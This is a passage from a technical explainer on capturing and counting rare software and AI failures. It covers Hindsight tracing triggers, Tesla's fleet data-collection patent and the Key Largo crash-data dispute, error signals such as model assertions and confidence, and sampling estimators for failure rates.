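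When machines can't send every triggered trace, they should all drop the same ones. Suppose a request has data on five machines, each of which can send only half of its triggered traces. If each machine chooses independently, the chance that all five parts survive is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Hindsight computes a priority from the trace identifier, so every machine ranks the traces in the same order. If all five keep the top half, 50% of the traces arrive complete. Dapper's second selection uses the same idea, but at the collector instead of on the machines themselves.

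To test these protections, Zhang and colleagues ran three triggers at once, which fired on 0.1%, 1% and 50% of requests, and limited each agent to sending 1 megabyte of data a second. Hindsight captured nearly all the traces that the first two triggers selected, at loads of up to 28,000 requests a second. It collected about 2,000 complete traces a second in total. At the highest load, the third trigger selected 14,000 requests a second. Subtracting the other two triggers' traces from the total shows that Hindsight could have kept only about 12% of those. The time needed to follow breadcrumbs rose but stayed below 100 milliseconds.

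The excessive trigger thus does not interfere with the others, but the system would still lose most of the real failures that only this trigger detects. A hash sets each run's priority regardless of how serious the run is, so such a failure would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of reaching the store, the same as the harmless runs around it.

### The comparison with 93 services

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues built an artificial application with 93 services, whose connections and workloads they derived from published traces of the Chinese company Alibaba. They marked a random 1% of requests as failures at the moment each request finished. The tail sampler looked for the mark in the trace, while Hindsight received a trigger call directly. The load ranged up to 14,000 requests a second, and the conference version gives the same results as the preprint:

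| Method | Marked requests with a complete trace | Loss of peak throughput | Highest network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Almost none | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail sampling, application waits for collector | At best 47 a second, at 6,000 requests a second | 42% | 72.2 MB/s |
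| Hindsight | 99% to 100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

Tail sampling failed here because the network and the collector could not accept all the data. The machines' outgoing queues filled up, and each machine dropped whatever did not fit. At the highest load, 98.8% of the traces the tail sampler captured had missing pieces, and it delivered fewer complete traces of failures than head sampling did. Making the application wait until the collector had accepted the data reduced the losses but slowed the application. The best result was 47 traces a second, about 78% of the 60 marked requests produced each second at a load of 6,000 requests a second.

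With more collectors, tail sampling would have handled a higher load before these losses began, and an operator with modest traffic may never see them. At 1,000 requests a second, well above the 12 a second of the earlier example service, tail sampling caught practically everything. The experiment supports Hindsight mainly for services with heavy traffic or very detailed traces.

Hindsight's 99% to 100% also leaves out recall, because the researchers marked the failures themselves and called the trigger for each one. This made the first factor in the formula for a usable record, the chance that the trigger fires, 100% by design, so the result measures only the other two factors.

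A smaller test measured the overhead under harsher conditions, using two services that only passed requests along. They handled 71,000 requests a second without tracing, 70,400 with Hindsight, and 41,400 with tail sampling. With tail sampling, the overloaded collector also discarded 94% of the trace data.

### How long the data survive

The event horizon is the time between writing data to the buffer and overwriting them. If *M* is the memory available for traces and *w* the rate at which new data fill it, the horizon is

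*T* = *M* / *w*

Hindsight starts deleting at 80% of capacity, so with the default capacity of one gigabyte, *M* is about 800 megabytes. A machine that fills 16 megabytes a second then has a horizon of 50 seconds. The rate should count the space used, because a request that leaves only 2 kilobytes on a machine still occupies a 32-kilobyte buffer. Zhang and colleagues considered smaller buffers, which waste less space but give the agent more to index.

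A trace survives if the coordinator reaches every machine the request visited within time *T* of the request's last write there. The coordinator usually takes negligible time to reach a machine, so survival depends almost entirely on how soon the trigger fires. The machine that keeps data for the shortest time sets the limit for the whole trace. If one busy server keeps data for 5 seconds and all the others keep it for a minute, the trigger must fire within 5 seconds.

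Zhang and colleagues tested this by delaying the triggers. With 10 megabytes of memory per agent, nearly all traces were complete without a delay. The share fell to 58% with a delay of 500 milliseconds and to below 20% with 600 milliseconds. With 100 megabytes, over 90% of traces were complete with a delay of 3 seconds, but fewer than 20% were complete with 6.4 seconds.

These results fit the formula well. If the smaller memory turned over in about half a second, ten times as much memory should last about 5 seconds, and it failed between 3 and 6.4 seconds. The default gigabyte should then last around 50 seconds, close to the researchers' estimate of about a minute. The drop is steep, so a trigger that is slightly too slow loses most of its traces. An operator who adds a slower check, or whose traffic doubles, may go from capturing nearly everything to very little.

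The operator can lengthen the horizon by adding memory or by having Hindsight record only a share *q* of requests, chosen by trace identifier so that all machines agree. Recording a share *q* stretches the horizon from *T* to *T*/*q* but limits the captured failures to the same share. Stretching 50 seconds to an hour would require a *q* of 1/72, or 1.4%, which is close to 1% head sampling.

### Failures that a program can detect in time

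Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to what they call symptomatic edge cases, where a program can observe the effects soon after the cause. Their examples are errors, long delays and overfull queues. They expect a trigger to arrive quickly or not at all, and consider a horizon of tens of seconds sufficient. This covers a large and useful class of failures in conventional software services, including most of those for which operators already use tail sampling.

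The symptom must also be visible to the application. In their 2022 preprint, Zhang and colleagues give the example of brief network congestion, which Hindsight can't detect unless it slows a request enough to set off a trigger. Liblit and colleagues' method of random sampling inside programs let engineers label runs as failures after they had ended and then look for what those runs had in common. With Hindsight, if a request is labeled too late, its trace data is no longer in the buffer.

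The AI agent's wrong booking from the earlier example does not set off any of the ready-made triggers. The traveller notices it six weeks later, and keeping the data that long at 16 megabytes a second would take about 58 terabytes of buffer on every machine the request visited.

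## Triggers sent to car fleets, 2018 to 2026

A driver-assistance system can fail without setting off any of the triggers supplied with Hindsight. If the car's neural network doesn't recognise a tyre lying in the road, the software reports no error and takes no longer than usual. But the carmaker can program its cars to look for tyres. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent owned by Tesla, describes a way to do this. Tesla first filed an application in the United States in September 2018, applied for international protection a year later, and received the European patent in May 2025. The inventor, Andrej Karpathy, used to run Tesla's AI work.

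The aim is to collect training images. A network does badly on scenes that seldom appear in its training data, such as a bicycle on the front rack of a bus, so the trigger describes a scene that engineers already know is difficult, whether or not the car makes a mistake in it.

### A small classifier inside the driving network

If the network has trouble with tunnel exits, engineers first collect perhaps 100 to 1,000 labelled images, some with tunnel exits and some without. They feed these images to a copy of the cars' network. Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. The engineers take the list from an intermediate layer, such as the second to last, and train a small classifier to tell from those numbers whether the image contains a tunnel exit. Researchers call such a classifier a probe, and they later built similar ones for language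 models.

So few examples can be enough because the large network has already learned to pick out the shapes and objects in a road scene. The small classifier only has to learn which combination of them indicates a tunnel exit. The network's final output would be less useful to the classifier because it keeps only what the car needs for its existing tasks. In one of Karpathy's examples, the final output has 32 numbers and the layer before it has 64. Some scenes need an earlier layer than others, so engineers can train classifiers on several layers and compare their accuracy on images set aside for testing.

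In its simplest form, the classifier is a list of weights *w*, one for each number *h* in the layer's output, plus a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

If the layer produces only two numbers, 0.9 and 0.2, and the classifier has weights of 1 and −0.5 and no constant, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Scores in the patent run from −1 to 1, and the car would upload this image at a threshold of 0.5, one of the patent's examples. A real layer may produce 1,024 numbers, but the car already computes them to drive, so the trigger adds about a thousand multiplications. To find something small, such as a shopping cart, the car can apply the classifier at many places in the image, which takes more computation.

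A classifier with 1,024 weights and a constant takes up about 4 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Tesla could send it to cars over Wi-Fi or a mobile network without changing the software that drives them. Karpathy writes that a classifier for cobblestone roads could start gathering images within minutes. Engineers can use such a classifier to request images of a scene that no car has reported. Windows Error Reporting also let engineers request more data through a server, but only after a computer had reported a problem.

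This convenience depends on the driving network staying the same. If Tesla retrains the network, the 700th number in a layer may no longer represent what it did before, which would make the classifier's old weights useless. A company will therefore have to retrain its triggers as often as it updates its network. The patent allows for this by letting old classifiers expire and sending out new ones.

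### When the car looks and what it sends

A high score need not be enough for an upload. Engineers can attach further conditions to each classifier and combine them with AND and OR:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | Look for tunnel exits when the map shows one nearby |
| Time of day | Capture tunnels only at dawn and dusk |
| Vehicle | Accept images only from a certain type of car |
| Driver's actions | The driver has just switched off the automated driving feature, or has turned the wheel beyond a set angle |
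| Time on the road | Wait until the car has been driving for 20 minutes |
| Time since the last capture | Capture at most once every 30 minutes |

Checking some of these before computing the score saves processing. The recent switch-off, or disengagement, is the closest to a sign of failure, because a driver may take over when the car does something wrong. But a driver may also take over to leave the motorway, so engineers would still have to review the images.

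The car can send each image with its score, the time and place, the weather, the car's speed, steering and braking, and whether automated driving was on. It can also include the version numbers of the driving software, the network and the classifier. Without the version numbers, an engineer who receives an image of an unrecognised tyre can't tell whether the current network still has the problem.

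A car might store 100 classifiers but run only 40 at a time to save processing power. If it rotates them evenly, each one runs 40% of the time, and a classifier with 80% recall finds only 32% of the scenes it was trained to detect. To reduce this loss, Tesla's server can make cars run a particular classifier when they approach a place where other cars have already found something.

The server can also request images from cars near such a place, whatever the classifier's score. A classifier trained on a few hundred tyres may recognise one from the left lane and miss it from the right. The extra images show engineers some of these misses, which the images selected by the classifier can't. They don't form a baseline sample, though, because a car must first have recognised something there, so a type of tyre that the classifier misses from every angle wouldn't trigger a request.

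### How false alarms block real captures

Limiting a classifier to one capture every 30 minutes prevents a car from sending hundreds of pictures of the same traffic jam. It also means that a false alarm can use up the car's allowance just before a real tyre appears. If false alarms occur at random, λ times an hour, and each upload blocks the classifier for *T* hours, the share of driving time in which it is free to upload is

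1 / (1 + λ*T*)

Suppose a car checks ten images a second and the classifier wrongly fires on one harmless image in 10,000. That gives 3.6 false alarms an hour. With a half-hour limit between uploads, the classifier can trigger an upload only 1 / (1 + 1.8), or 36%, of the time, so a recall of 80% falls to about 29%. With a tenth as many false alarms, it could trigger an upload 85% of the time, and the car would capture 68% of the tyres. A lower false positive rate saved reviewers' time in the earlier example of a million runs a day. With a limit on uploads, it also lets the operator capture more real cases.

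Karpathy mentions a different rule, under which the car keeps only the highest-scoring image from one location in the last ten minutes. This avoids part of the problem, because an image of a real tyre can replace a lower-scoring false alarm if the car hasn't already sent it.

When the images reach Tesla, a person or a more accurate model discards the false alarms and labels the rest. Tesla then retrains the driving network on the labeled images and sends the improved version to the cars. The patent covers this whole loop, including the car's use of the new network.

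The patent describes a design and reports no tests. It gives no figures for recall, false positive rate or number of images collected, and the "minutes" for cobblestones are a prediction. Much of the text lists options that apply "in some embodiments", so it is poor evidence of what Tesla's cars do. The privacy protections are also optional, as Tesla "may" anonymise locations and the method "may" require the owner's consent.

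### Stop signs behind leaves

Tesla has given at least one public account of such a campaign. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarises a conference talk in which Karpathy explained how his team taught Autopilot to recognise stop signs partly hidden by foliage. The engineers noticed the problem partly because the boxes that the software drew around these signs flickered. They trained a detector on the hidden signs in their existing images and sent it to the fleet to collect similar images. The cars returned tens of thousands of examples, which the team used to improve the model.

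The talk is better evidence than the patent because it describes something Tesla did. Its summary doesn't report how many images the engineers had to discard, how many partly hidden signs the detector missed, or how much the model improved. The last two matter most for rare failures. A detector trained on half-hidden signs will tend to find other half-hidden signs, so a sign with only one red corner showing may not be collected.

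The flicker itself could have served as a trigger. An engineer could write a rule that saves a clip whenever a stop sign appears, disappears and reappears within a second. Such a rule needs no training examples and would also respond to causes nobody had thought of, such as glare. Karpathy described hand-written triggers in another talk in 2021. They catch only failures that produce some inconsistency, so the flicker rule would miss a sign that the network never detects.

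Tesla has also described a "shadow mode", in which a model runs in the background while a person drives and the software compares the model's decisions with the driver's. If the driver brakes hard when the model would have continued at full speed, the car can keep the data. The patent's design would work here too, because the network can analyse images without controlling the car.

Comparing the driver's actions with the software's output can reveal errors the software does not report, but the signal is rough. The driver may have braked for a reason the cameras could not detect, or may have been the one who made the mistake. If both the driver and the software miss a hazard, no trigger fires. The comparison is also much less useful once the assistance system is driving, because the driver's judgement then shows only in interventions, and a driver who is not watching the road does not intervene.

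### The snapshot from Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for his phone. He said he was using Autopilot. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

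A collision is easy for a trigger to detect, and the trigger worked in this case. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the normal procedure. After a crash, the car's computer packs the relevant data into one compressed file, called a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the file and distributes its contents across several servers. The company can then produce a video showing what the car's software detected and what it planned to do.

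Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla immediately after the collision and that a server sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking the file for deletion, which was standard practice for Teslas after such an upload.

This is a sensible way to save space when the images are of stop signs, because Tesla can easily replace a lost one with an image from another car. After a crash, however, it left the only copy that anyone could easily find with Tesla, which the victims might sue.

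### Five years without the data

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. From May 2023, their lawyers asked for the crash data and the video. Tesla says it looked for the snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot under either. It concluded that the car had never sent one and told the plaintiffs so.

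The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. About two months after the crash, one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged for the patrol's investigator, David Riso, to visit a Tesla service centre, and he took two of the computers there. One ran the central screen, and the other ran Autopilot and held the snapshot. A technician worked on the screen's computer and told Riso that the data were corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. Tesla acknowledged that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data during the visit, according to court documents that Thadani and Siddiqui cite.

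Marking a file for deletion usually removes only the record of where it is stored. The contents remain until the computer reuses the space. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that the Autopilot computer starts automatic processes when it powers up, which can include software updates. Any of these could have overwritten the snapshot.

The plaintiffs obtained both computers in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, strongly opposed this, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could examine the data. In October, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's storage on his laptop. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and a record of Tesla confirming that it had received the snapshot.

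The file had lasted five and a half years. A computer in police storage writes almost nothing, so its event horizon can become very long. A working car might have overwritten the file much sooner.

### Mistake or concealment

The two sides agree that Tesla received the snapshot in 2019, but they disagree about why Tesla could not produce it. According to testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team, someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. The plaintiffs argued that the deletion was deliberate. They also accused Tesla of persuading the police investigator not to ask for the snapshot, trying to overwrite the copy in the car, and making false statements to the court, including that Autopilot had not been on and that Tesla had already handed over all its Autopilot data.

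Tesla admitted the data had been on its servers from the start, but called its failure to find them a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. It said its engineers had searched carefully in the usual places and that it "had never before encountered" such circumstances. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, later described the company as "clumsy". He told the jury that Tesla had no reason to hide a record that helped its defence.

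The testimony about deletion is hard to reconcile with the admission that the data were there all along. Both could be true if someone removed the index entries but left the files, though this is only a guess. Judge Beth Bloom did not establish why Tesla's searches had failed.

The plaintiffs asked her to decide the whole case against Tesla as a penalty, or at least to treat the car as proven defective. In April 2025 she refused. She found insufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and was not persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy them. She noted that, three months before the trial, the plaintiffs had everything they had requested. But she called Tesla's conduct a "negligent failure" and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

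The judge ruled that the plaintiffs had not provided the very strong proof of bad faith that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida requires before it will decide a case as a penalty. She did not rule on whether Tesla hid the data.

### What the recovered record showed

The plaintiffs used the snapshot to make a video showing that the car's software detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the parked truck. At a steady 62 miles an hour, those distances leave 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said that radar data in a separate log showed the truck from more than 350 feet away, which would be nearly four seconds before impact at that speed.

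Both sides relied on the video at the trial. Tesla argued that it proved McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs argued that it proved the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him. The jury had the distances and the planned path from the record, but still had to decide how to divide responsibility between McGee and Tesla.

It also shows that a collision trigger doesn't detect the software's mistake itself. The plan to drive through the truck was already wrong before the crash. If McGee had looked up and swerved in time, a trigger that responds only to collisions would have kept no record of it.

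In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The award was $242,570,000, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report on the case. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that about $42.5 million of this was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages.

It is unclear how much the missing data affected the award. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) called the evidence about the data irrelevant and highly prejudicial. It complained that three witnesses had testified about nothing else, and that the judge had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages only after the jury had heard the evidence. It also quoted the plaintiffs' main expert on liability, who had told the press that she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up". Tesla had an interest in this explanation because it supported a new trial.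 In a webinar on the verdict, two outside specialists, Philip Koopman and Mike Nelson, pointed to Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers, and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Insurance Journal reports that neither suggested the missing data had angered the jury.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, concluding that the evidence at trial "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In September, the plaintiffs asked that court to let the award stand, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The appeal was still open in November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash.

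### Who holds the record

The Key Largo crash met the conditions in the earlier formula for a usable record, because the trigger fired, the data were still in the car, and the upload reached the server. But investigators also had to be able to find the record, and for more than five years they could not, a problem that better sensors or a faster trigger would not have solved.

Tesla took an empty search result as evidence that the car had sent nothing. A list of every snapshot received, stored separately from the data and their index, would have shown that the car had sent one. Tesla could have made the list entry from the confirmation its server sent in 2019, but the only known copy of that confirmation was in the car. The plaintiffs could not check Tesla's answer until they had the car's computer, because Tesla controlled the servers, the index and the search.

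A second copy outside the company's control solved the problem in this case, but it survived only by luck, because the car had already marked it for deletion and the service visit could have destroyed it. Insurance Journal reports that Nelson, in the same webinar, also described cases in which an insurer had sold the wreck and its parts had ended up all over North America. He and Koopman advised owners to have the car put on hold after a serious crash and to let nobody touch its computer.

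That advice may no longer be enough. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been restricting access to crash data in its cars, and that he could not extract the snapshot if the same accident happened today.

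## Recognising a model's mistakes without labels, 2017 to 2026

To catch a bad plan like the one in Key Largo before the crash, a trigger would have needed some sign that the plan was wrong. Such signs are hard to find for AI models in general, because a wrong answer usually looks like a right one. A deployed model's answer can also seldom be checked against a label, meaning a correct answer from a person or a reliable measurement. Engineers therefore have to look for indirect signs of error.

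### Rules that outputs should not break

One sign is an output that contradicts another, like the flickering stop signs. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such contradictions into triggers. A model assertion is a short piece of code that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, which is zero if it finds no problem. They wrote six for four tasks, then checked 50 random flagged cases for each:

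| Task | Rule | Flagged cases with a real model error |
|---|---|---|
| TV news | A face that stays in place during a scene keeps its identity, gender and hair colour | 100% |
| Traffic video | A vehicle does not vanish and quickly return | 96% |
| Traffic video | A vehicle does not appear for only a moment | 88% |
| Traffic video | Three vehicles do not overlap heavily | 100% |
| Self-driving data | The camera and the laser scanner detect the same vehicles | 98% |
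| Heart recordings | The diagnosis does not change and change back within 30 seconds | 100% |

No rule took more than 60 lines of code. By the rule of three, 50 correct flags out of 50 are still consistent with up to 6% of flags being false alarms. The news figure may also overstate the rule's precision, because the research lab that supplied the footage already knew those segments were problematic. Precision also doesn't measure the errors a rule misses, such as a vehicle that neither the camera nor the laser scanner detects.

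An operator's choice of rules also depends on the data it records. The self-driving data had only two images a second, too few for the flicker rule.

Kang and colleagues also used the flagged images to choose what people should label for retraining. Their method favours the rules whose number of alarms fell most after the last round of training, and divides a quarter of the labelling budget evenly among all the rules. On a single traffic video, it reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing images at random or by low confidence. On the heart recordings, a single rule did about as well as choosing by low confidence.

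Some rules can also be used to correct the mistake. If a car vanishes for one frame, software can fill in its position from the frames before and after. Training on such corrections raised the traffic model's score on a standard detection measure from 34.4 to 49.9 without human labels.

### Low confidence and unfamiliar inputs

An engineer has to think of a rule before using it, whereas a classifier already produces a number that might reveal its errors. Its last step, called softmax, turns a score *z* for each possible answer *k* into a probability:

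*p*ₖ = e^*z*ₖ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + … + e^*z*ₙ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether a low probability for a classifier's answer could signal a mistake. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 50% for a useless signal and 100% for a perfect one. It was 97% for a network that read handwritten digits and 87% for one that sorted small photographs into a hundred classes. The signal also helped to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as printed letters shown to the digit network (AUROC 85%).

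The ranking was useful, but the probabilities were misleading. The digit network's wrong answers had an average probability of 86%, and images of random noise averaged 91%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, a trigger set to fire below 80% would have missed over half of the noise images. The probabilities were this high partly because they are calculated with exponentials. With two possible answers, a lead of 2 in the score gives a probability of 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

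A high AUROC can also hide many false alarms when errors are rare, because it compares one correct answer with one wrong answer regardless of how common each is. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported a second measure that accounts for the error rate. It was only 48% for the digit network, which was wrong 1.7% of the time.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported a method that detected unfamiliar images much better than the original signal did. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described that signal as a general-purpose baseline that was hard to beat.

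### Errors made with high confidence

A trigger that fires on low confidence can't catch errors the model makes with high confidence. In the traffic video, Kang and colleagues' rules found such errors at about the 94th percentile of the model's confidence.

Language models can also be wrong when they appear certain. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then repeated the questions after a short introduction, for example from a child who wanted help with a school project, and collected the answers that were now wrong. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first word or word fragment, its lead over the runner-up, and how far repeated answers agreed in meaning. Even with the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, 10% to 40% of the errors were classed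 as certain.

Training a model to follow instructions made this worse. For one model, Mistral, about 20% of the errors had a probability above 0.5 before this training, and about 20% were above 0.9 after it. Current chatbots also receive this kind of training, but Simhi and colleagues used fairly small models and factual questions, so the exact shares may not apply to them.

An agent's run has thousands of such probabilities and no single one for the result, so an operator might simply ask a model whether the run succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tried this on 100 programming tasks. After one agent had changed the code, another agent built on the same model inspected the change, without running any tests, and estimated the chance that it was correct:

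| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

With an AUROC this close to 50%, failed and successful runs get nearly the same estimates, so no threshold separates them well. Raising the threshold could have helped if the estimates had merely been too high. Asking for estimates during the run didn't help much either. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs, but by similar amounts in successes and failures.

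Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs worked better. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave a change an 85% chance of being correct. An agent told to look for bugs noticed that another function would still leave out the new data and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. Across all models, the share of failed changes that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. However, GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad changes, so its reviews were less overconfident but no better at finding failures. A bug-hunting review cost $0.52 on average, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

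*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found GPT-5.1 agents overconfident on all five of its benchmarks. As the agents had to report more about their uncertainty, the average success rate across five models fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. This small drop suggests that this kind of instrumentation can affect how agents perform.

Users' next actions can signal a mistake regardless of the model's confidence. Henley (2024), in *Evaluating your AI models in the wild*, recalls an AI feature at Microsoft that people seemed to like because they used it repeatedly. More detailed logs showed that they were accepting its suggestions and immediately undoing them. Software can detect an undo without relying on feedback buttons, which Henley says only a single-digit percentage of users click. If the user then types something else, the operator also gets an approximate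 label. However, this method misses errors that users don't notice, such as a wrong date on a travel booking.

### Why flagged records give the wrong counts

All these triggers select an unrepresentative set of runs, and collecting more flagged records does not reduce this selection bias. If an agent times out as often as it books the wrong date, a trigger that catches 90% of the timeouts but 10% of the wrong bookings will store nine timeouts for every wrong booking. An engineer who reads only these records will conclude that timeouts are the main problem. Lowering the trigger's threshold will also increase the number of recorded failures, even if the agent has not changed.

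A baseline sample does, provided that the operator knows the probability of keeping each run. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it did not, and let πᵢ be the probability that the operator keeps it. The estimated number of failures is

*N̂* = sum of *y*ᵢ / πᵢ over the kept runs

Inverse-probability weighting counts each kept failure as 1/πᵢ failures, where πᵢ is the probability that the operator keeps it. A failure kept with a probability of 1% counts as 100, because on average it represents itself and 99 others that the operator did not keep. The estimate is unbiased because each failure adds 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, which averages to πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1. Weighting can't account for failures that had no chance of being kept, such as those in unflagged runs when a trigger is used without a baseline sample.

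The service with a million runs a day has 1,000 serious failures in 100 days. If its trigger flags 800 and the operator keeps them all, each counts as 1. The 1% baseline sample should contain about two of the other 200. Each of those two counts as 100, so the estimated total is 1,000.

Luck affects this estimate considerably. A single failure's contribution has a variance of

π × (1/π)² − 1² = (1 − π)/π

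For π = 0.01 this is 99. The flagged failures add no variance because the operator always keeps them, so the total variance is 200 × 99 = 19,800, and the standard deviation is about 141. With a 1% random sample and no trigger, the standard deviation would be about 315.

The estimate can only change in steps of 100. The sample has a 27% chance of containing exactly two missed failures, which gives the correct estimate of 1,000, a 27% chance of containing one, which gives 900, and a 13% chance of containing none. With none, the estimate is 800 and the trigger appears to have perfect recall, although it missed a fifth of the failures.

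### A million and a half records to check

This calculation assumes that the operator can tell which of the kept runs failed. Over the 100 days, the trigger also produces about 500,000 false alarms, and the baseline sample adds about 995,000 runs. Checking them all at a minute each would take one person about 12 working years.

The operator therefore needs a second selection, and the probabilities of the two selections multiply. If reviewers read a random 1% of the baseline sample, they have 9,950 runs to read, which is manageable. But an unflagged failure then has only a 0.01 × 0.01 chance of reaching them, and each one that does counts as 10,000 failures in the estimate. The standard deviation for these 200 failures rises to about 1,414, which makes the estimate useless.

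Reviewers who only want to find examples can ignore the probability of selecting each trace. Husain and Shankar recommend searching for signs that accompany a known failure, such as repeated attempts or a particular sequence of tools. They also describe a setup in which a coding agent groups similar traces, waits for a person to label some, and then looks for more like them. These are good ways to understand a failure, but they can't show how common it is, because the selection probabilities are unknown.

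### Language models as graders

A language model can read far more records than people can, but its own false positives distort the count. If a grader detects a share *r* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless runs, and the true failure rate is θ, the measured rate is

θ_measured = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

In the million-run service, a grader with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would report 9 real failures and 1,000 false ones a day, so the operator would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 100.

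If *r* and *f* are known, the operator can solve the equation for θ, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (θ_measured − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For very rare failures, this requires an extremely accurate value of *f*. If the true false positive rate is 0.11% and the operator uses 0.10%, the corrected figure is too high by about 111 failures a day, when only ten occur. Measuring *f* to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 records that people have confirmed are harmless. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) both use a small set of human labels to correct for a grader's errors. The first estimates a model's failure rate, and the second adjusts the threshold for a test of whether that rate is acceptable. Both methods are more practical for failures that occur in a few percent of runs than for failures that occur once in 100,000.

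Pinterest has used a language model this way in production, though to grade users' posts rather than AI runs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year and estimates what share of views go to posts that break a given rule. Each post's chance of entering the day's sample depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A small constant gives even posts with very low scores some chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the system weights each label by the inverse of the post's chance of selection. People check a random part of the same sample to monitor the model's errors.

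Across three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.4 times, compared with sampling by views alone. The estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would have given different results. In a simulation, a much less accurate risk score left the estimate almost unbiased but made the confidence interval 63% wider.

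Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in the simulation, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a violation with a low score had a tiny chance of selection and an enormous weight if selected. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so it is unclear how well the system works for its rarest violations.

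### Choosing what people should check

An operator can also use a model's predictions for every record and spend human effort where those predictions are least certain. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to do this without biasing the estimate. Let *f*(*X*ᵢ) now be the model's prediction for record *i*, *Y*ᵢ the true label, and π(*X*ᵢ) the probability that a person checks it. The variable ξᵢ is 1 if the person does check it and 0 otherwise. The estimated average over *n* records is

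θ̂ = (1/*n*) × sum of [ *f*(*X*ᵢ) + (*Y*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ)) × ξᵢ/π(*X*ᵢ) ]

Every record contributes its prediction to the estimate, and a checked record also contributes a correction, which is the true outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) minus the prediction, divided by the probability of checking. Suppose a grader gives a run a 0.1 chance of failure and a person checks such runs with a probability of 0.2. If the run did fail, it contributes 0.1 + 0.9/0.2 = 4.6 when checked and 0.1 when not. The average is 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1, the correct value for a failure. For a harmless run, the average is 0. Poor predictions therefore don't bias the estimate.

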